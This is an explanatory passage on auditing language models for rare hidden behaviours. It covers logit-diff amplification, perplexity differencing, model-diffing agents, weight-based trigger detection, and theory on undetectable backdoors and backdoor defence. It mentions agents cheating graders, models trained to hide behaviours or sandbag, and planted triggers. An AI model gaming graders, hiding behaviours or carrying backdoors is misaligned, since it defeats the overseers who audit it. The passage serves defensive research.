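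Liu and colleagues' October 2026 method does not need an unsafe version. It generates many responses in parallel and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to end in the rare behaviour. It copies responses in the promising groups, drops some of the others, and adjusts the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. Suppose 10 of 1,000 unfinished responses look promising, and the method expands them to 500. Each copy then has a weight of 1 in 50,000, so the method can detect much rarer outcomes with the same 1,000 responses. The estimate is correct on average however the groups are chosen, although poor groups make it noisier.

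These three methods reduce the number of responses needed per prompt, but they don't help find the prompt. Suppose 1 prompt in 10,000 causes a harmful response once in 10,000 tries. Plain sampling would need about 300 million prompts, with one response each, for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the harmful response. With 500 importance-sampled responses per prompt, the total falls to 15 million responses, but the developer still has to draw 30,000 prompts for a 95 per cent chance of including the one that causes harm. The methods save nothing for the localized policy, which takes its extreme action every time, because one response per prompt is already enough. To need fewer than 3/e prompts, the developer has to search for the prompt instead of sampling at random.

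## Searching for the inputs where a policy departs most

A search for extreme contexts needs a good place to start.

### Where to look first

Prompts where rewards vary widely are good places to search because the tilted optimum moves furthest from the reference on them. A developer can find these prompts before training by sampling 16 responses to each prompt from the reference, scoring them, and sorting the prompts by the standard deviation of their scores. In the earlier example with normally distributed rewards, 16 responses are plenty to distinguish a standard deviation of 12 from one of 1.

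Pass/fail rewards need a different rule. Their spread is widest on tasks that the reference passes half the time, but the optimal policy diverges most on tasks that the reference almost never passes. All 16 responses to such a task would probably fail, so the measured spread would be zero. The tasks to inspect after training are those that the reference failed every time and the policy now passes every time.

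Tasks where the policy can see or change the scorer are also worth checking closely, because the policy can find the scorer's flaws more easily. This may help explain METR's results for o3. But agents in Thaman's tests also cheated when the grader used hidden data, so a hidden scorer isn't necessarily safe. A developer could run each task twice, once with the scoring code readable and once with it hidden, and compare the divergences.

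Prompts that resemble training tasks are worth testing because a habit rewarded in training is likely to carry over to them. The most revealing ones differ from the training tasks in a way that makes the habit harmful, as in the earlier example of an agent that deletes the only copies of files.

Missing an extreme choice does more harm when the stakes are high, though high stakes don't make such a choice more likely. If an extreme action on a hospital's records would do 1,000 times as much harm as one on a draft email, the hospital task deserves priority even if it is 100 times less likely to produce one. Extreme choices are more likely in unprecedented contexts, because training has corrected few mistakes there and the reward model is less reliable. Logs of past use contain few of these contexts, so someone has to write them.

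After release, users' reactions can also guide the search. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had reasoning models look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened. These were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, a user had asked for an Excel macro in ambiguous terms, and ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows without suggesting a backup. However, reviewers must still read about half as many conversations to find a violation, and the method doesn't help when the user never notices the harm.

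### What training records can show

Developers may not need to search for new inputs if the extreme behaviour already appears in their training logs. Reward can shape a policy only if it occurs during training, so a rare reward large enough to have a strong effect should stand out in the logs.

In the earlier heavy-tailed example, a policy gets a reward above one million once in 10,000 tries. A run with 192,000 prompts and 8 responses to each produces about 1.5 million responses. About 150 of them would have rewards above one million, and sorting the log by reward would put them at the top. METR relies on the same idea when it inspects anomalously high scores.

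The argument is much weaker for pass/fail rewards, because a cheat that passes earns 1, just like an honest solution. The developer would have to sort by something else, such as the divergence or the reference's pass rate on each task.

It also fails if behaviour generalizes to inputs that never occurred in training. A policy might learn to pursue whatever its reward measures, work out how a new task is scored, and take a one-in-a-million action on its first attempt. This is speculative, but there is good evidence for a milder version. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) describes a small model fine-tuned on medical advice, 5 per cent of which was bad. About once in 10,000 tries, the model gave a harmful reply to a user who said they'd "had enough of my husband". Searching the training data would have revealed the bad medical advice, but not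 its effect on advice about marriage.

### Amplifying the change between two models

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, made such replies easier to find by exaggerating the effect of training. At each token, its method computes the logits of the model before and after training and adds a multiple of the difference:

amplified logits = logits after + α × (logits after − logits before)

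It samples a token from the amplified logits, adds it to the text, and repeats. In terms of probabilities, each token's new probability is proportional to

π(a) × [π(a) / π₀(a)]^α

The KL divergence uses the logarithm of the ratio in brackets. Suppose training has raised a token's probability from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000, a ratio of 100. With α = 1, amplification multiplies the probability by about 100 again, to roughly 1 per cent.

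The table shows how much this helped in three tests. The last two columns give the number of responses needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

| Behaviour | Ordinary rate | Amplified rate | Responses needed, ordinary | Responses needed, amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful reply after training on 5% bad medical advice | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 | 30,000 | 90 |
| Planted phrase, without its trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 | 15,000 | 150 |
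| Compliance with a harmful request, 5% of the way through training | None in 50,000 | 1 in 25 | Unknown | 75 |

The last row suggests that amplification can give an early warning. By the end of that training run, the model complied with the request in 1 in 100 ordinary responses, while the model from before the run never did in 50,000. The harm was slight, though, because the request was to say something harmful about a birthday party, and most of the published replies were petty insults.

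Amplified rates overstate how common a behaviour is, so Goodfire recommends the method for finding behaviours and not for measuring them. The value of α also has to be chosen carefully, because the responses stop making sense if it is too high. It was 0.3 for the medical test, 1 for the planted phrase and 20 for the early warning, which used a larger value because the difference in logits is small early in training.

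Amplification can't reveal a perfectly localized policy, because where the policy copies the reference exactly, the ratio is 1, and raising it to any power leaves it at 1. The method found the planted phrase without the trigger only because the model sometimes printed the phrase when the trigger was absent. Goodfire notes that a perfect sleeper agent would never do so.

Two related methods also use differences in logits. *Diff Mining* (2026) ranks tokens by how often their logits are among those that change most across many texts. On models with planted biases, a single pass found tokens related to roughly a third of the biases. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* amplifies the differences to reveal tokens the model would normally rarely produce. It also works without the original model, using a reference prompted to behave safely instead.

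### Ranking responses by how differently the models predict them

Perplexity differencing searches for responses that have low perplexity under the trained model and high perplexity under the reference. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, so a lower value means the response is more predictable under the model. If the trained model gives every token in a response a probability of 0.9 and the reference gives each one 0.3, the perplexities are about 1.1 and 3.3.

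The method takes about 10,000 three-token openings from general text, has the trained model continue each one for up to 100 tokens, and sorts the results by the difference in perplexity. A person or another model then reads the top of the list. Sorting this way is close to ranking contexts by their estimated per-token divergence.

Researchers tried it on 76 models with planted behaviours, ranging from 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. For the vast majority, the top 100 responses revealed the behaviour. When the behaviour was to produce an exact sentence in response to a trigger, that sentence usually ranked first, even though the openings did not include the trigger. Using an unrelated model as the reference worked almost as well as using the original model.

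They also gave the ranked responses to an AI agent working on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have 14 kinds of planted behaviour among them and are trained not to disclose it. The agent identified the behaviour 73 per cent of the time on average, more often than with any other tool tested on the benchmark.

The method did not expose models trained to underperform deliberately on tests, and for one of them it found a decoy habit of using double negatives. It also missed a model's trained assumption that the user is female, which none of the top 100 responses clearly showed. Finding no sign of hidden behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a model has none.

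### Sampling inputs on which two models disagree

Perplexity differencing starts from openings that someone else wrote, whereas *Model-Diff* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) searches the space of inputs itself. It starts with random tokens and changes them gradually until the text is reasonably predictable to one model. It then reweights the samples so that every text within a chosen range of predictability counts equally, and records how predictable each text is to the other model. For example, "i=i+1" would be natural to a model trained on code, but one trained on mathematics might treat it as a false equation.

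The same process is repeated starting from the second model. Texts that fall within the chosen range for both models put the two sets of counts on a common scale. The method then estimates how many inputs produce each level of disagreement and provides examples to read. The researchers used it on versions of GPT-2 and Llama, and found distinctive patterns in a copy of a model with noise added to its weights.

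This measures disagreement about the input text, which may differ from disagreement about what to do next. Two models could assign the same probability to a request to free up disk space, but only one might then delete the backup. Counting every text equally also makes a rare trigger very hard to find, because almost none of the possible texts contain it.

### Agents that propose and check differences

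An AI agent can read responses from both models, guess what has changed, and test the guess on new prompts. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) used a simpler version of this method with a fixed list of prompts. They collected responses from two models to 1,000 WildChat prompts, had a language model describe the differences, grouped similar descriptions, and checked each group's summary on 500 other prompts.

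This method correctly found that a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. The description applied to only 3.4 per cent of the new prompts, but it identified the right model every time it applied. A behaviour confined to 1 context in 10,000 would probably not appear in 1,000 random prompts. Even if it appeared once, a single instance would hardly form a group.

The method missed the model that assumes the user is female. Kempf and colleagues later found that few of the WildChat prompts could bring out the assumption, and that the model never stated it in its responses. They suggest choosing prompts to suit the behaviours of interest. They also tried using KL divergence to find the tokens where two models disagreed most, but this mostly found differences in formatting.

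Google DeepMind's agents write their own prompts. Each agent starts from one of 50 seed prompts and has up to ten turns to investigate. It must assume that the two models are identical until it has strong evidence that they differ, and it can report that it found no difference.

To test the agents, the researchers gave one model a hidden instruction that applied only when a prompt had a certain feature. In one case, the model avoided the letter "e" whenever the prompt contained quotation marks, and an agent identified both the behaviour and its trigger. The agents were generally much better at identifying the behaviour than the trigger. In another example, the trigger was a spelling mistake, which none of the seed prompts contained, and the agent reported an unrelated difference in how the models answered "Are you Gemini?"

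Comparing two models worked better than examining one alone when the planted change was subtle, such as indenting Python code by two spaces instead of four. Google DeepMind says the rate of false alarms on identical models was low. But its agents also missed the assumption about the user's gender. They reported that the fine-tuned model wrote shorter and plainer answers, which was true but only a side effect of the training.

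### Reading weights and internal activity

A trigger that never appears in the test prompts may still leave a mark in the model's weights. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, look for that mark in four steps:

1. Subtract the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, one matrix at a time.
2. Use singular value decomposition, a standard technique in linear algebra, to find the directions in which each matrix changed most.
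3. Run ordinary conversations through the fine-tuned model and record how closely its activations align with each direction.
4. Flag any later input whose alignment falls outside the recorded range, then widen the range to include it.

The false-alarm rate falls as the model processes more conversations. By the same symmetry as for tail ranks, the nth ordinary input sets a new maximum or minimum along a given direction with probability 2/n. With 1,000 directions, the rate after 50,000 inputs should be at most about 4 per cent.

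In the experiments, it was below 1 per cent. The models contained planted triggers that made them comply with harmful requests. In eight of the nine set-ups, the method flagged 93 to 100 per cent of responses to prompts with the trigger. In the ninth it flagged 67 per cent, probably because the trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary conversations.

This method catches a trigger when someone uses it, but can't find it beforehand. It can also pick out odd inputs from a large collection. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three open models and read those with the most extreme alignments. They noticed that many of Qwen's directions involved emoji, then confirmed that Qwen used emoji in half of its responses to suitable prompts, compared with 26 per cent for OLMo and 6 per cent for Llama.

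They also tried KL divergence, but it gave no reliable sign of a planted trigger. They compared the first token of a poisoned model's responses across sets of prompts. Harmful requests usually got "Sorry", while harmless requests and harmful requests with the trigger often got "Sure". The triggered prompts therefore looked closer to harmless ones than the untriggered harmful prompts did.

The comparison was between sets of prompts within one model, so it isn't evidence against comparing a policy with its reference on the same prompt. If the reference outputs "Sorry" in response to a harmful request 99 per cent of the time, and the poisoned model never does when the trigger is present, the divergence on that prompt is at least 4.6 nats.

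But a large change on one prompt may also be intended. Zhong and Raghunathan measured how much fine-tuning had changed models' internal activity on each prompt. A cut-off that flagged about 2 per cent of ordinary conversations caught between 12 and 97 per cent of triggered prompts across five models, but it also flagged between 39 and 85 per cent of harmful prompts without the trigger. The same training had taught the models to refuse harmful requests and to obey the trigger, and both changes were large. A search that ranks contexts by divergence alone could likewise fill the top of its list with proper refusals, which is a good reason to compute tail ranks as well.

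Other methods try to read the hidden behaviour directly from the weights. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) puts several of them into a common form that turns each direction of change in the weights into a ranked list of words. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* keeps only the strongest direction in each matrix. This method worked well on AuditBench models that learned their hidden behaviour from synthetic documents, but barely helped on models that learned it from example conversations.

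### Triggers that are infeasible to find

Someone who controls training can plant a trigger that no practical search will find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company can make the model check for a digital signature hidden in the input, such as in the last digits of the requested amount. Anyone with the company's secret key can then get a loan approved by changing those digits.

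Without the key, it is computationally infeasible for someone who can only query the altered model to find even one input on which it differs from the original. Any search that relies on the models' outputs would therefore fail, including one for large per-context divergences. For two simpler kinds of model, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that even someone with all the weights and training data can't feasibly tell whether the model has a trigger. In these cases, the dishonest trainer follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers.

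These guarantees rest on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard for computers. The signature method works with any secure signature scheme, so if someone broke one scheme, triggers built with it could become findable, but a trainer could switch to another that was still secure. The guarantees against people with full access are more fragile because each depends on a particular problem. One involves lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and another involves finding a hidden group of fully connected points in a random network. A fast enough algorithm for either problem would undo the corresponding guarantee.

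Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that with the lattice-based construction, someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that manipulate the model even more strongly than the key does. They give a different construction for a restricted class of deep networks, in which the altered and unaltered models are so statistically similar that even unlimited computing power barely helps to tell them apart. Neither paper shows that ordinary training would create such a trigger.

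*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives some reason to think it would not. The paper covers attackers who plant a trigger only through the labels on training examples. If training on 1,000 labelled examples teaches a model to recognize the trigger, a defender with 1,000 similar examples can run the same training and get a model that recognizes it too. An attacker therefore can't use this method to plant a trigger that is too hard for the defender to learn. In tests on four language models, no trigger both worked reliably for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

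However, the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, which are what a search is meant to find. The theorem removes the cryptographic obstacle, but triggers are still hard to find because they are rare.

### When defence is provably possible

Recognizing a dangerous input when it arrives can be easier than finding it beforehand. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues study this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). An attacker chooses a function that answers yes or no, and is then given a random input, the trigger. They must change the function's answer on the trigger while changing at most a fraction ε of its answers overall. The defender sees either the original function with an ordinary input or the altered function with the trigger, and must say which.

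One defence is to predict what the original function would have answered on a suspicious input and compare this with the actual answer. The defender learns to make the prediction from a small sample of the function's other answers. A larger sample improves the prediction but is more likely to include an altered answer, so the defender uses many separate small samples and takes a majority vote.

How well this works depends on the VC dimension d of the function class, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. With a sample of about m inputs, the prediction is wrong with probability at most d/m, and the chance of including an altered answer is at most about mε. If d = 100, ε is one in a million and m = 10,000, each risk is at most about 1 per cent. Christiano and colleagues prove that, with unlimited computing power, near-certain defence is possible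 exactly when ε is much smaller than 1/d.

A defender with realistic computing power can still win if the class of functions is efficiently learnable. For decision trees of moderate size, when all inputs are equally likely, a defence takes no longer than running the tree once. But under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for general circuits of moderate size. Large neural networks are closer to such circuits than to decision trees, so these results don't guarantee an efficient defence for them.

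The trigger has to be random, because an attacker who could choose it could too easily plant an undetectable one. When extreme behaviour arises by accident, nobody chooses its contexts to evade detection, but they aren't random either.

### Do these methods work on behaviour that nobody planted?

Most of the success rates above come from behaviours that researchers planted, and many of those models sometimes show the planted behaviour in ordinary responses. A model that prints its secret phrase once in 5,000 ordinary responses is a poor stand-in for a policy that matches the reference except on one particular kind of request. Perplexity differencing, the fixed-prompt comparison and Google DeepMind's agents all missed the same planted assumption about the user's gender, which suggests that all three fail to find behaviour that has little effect on ordinary responses.

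Planted behaviours can also be harder to find than natural ones, because fine-tuning a small model on narrow data often damages it in other ways. The damaged model gives short answers and makes factual errors, which obscure the planted behaviour. For this reason, Google DeepMind attributes its failure on the gender model to a flaw in the test model.

Some evidence comes from ordinary training. When Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, their method detected a rise in the use of tables, from 0.7 to 13.9 per cent of responses. The emoji habit in Qwen is another example. Perplexity differencing also found a tendency to cite Chinese laws and political positions in one Qwen model but not in others. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tests for a suspected behaviour by training 3 to 25 per cent of a model's parameters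 to produce it. This separates models that tend towards the behaviour from those that don't. The paper applies the test to natural behaviours as well as planted ones, but it can only test for behaviours that someone already suspects.

The Gemini and Qwen habits were common enough to appear in a modest sample, so they provide little evidence about extreme choices that occur in 1 context out of 10,000. A fairer test would use a model that learned such a choice through reinforcement learning, in contexts of known rarity. The model would also show no sign of the choice when researchers applied perplexity differencing or amplification to other prompts.
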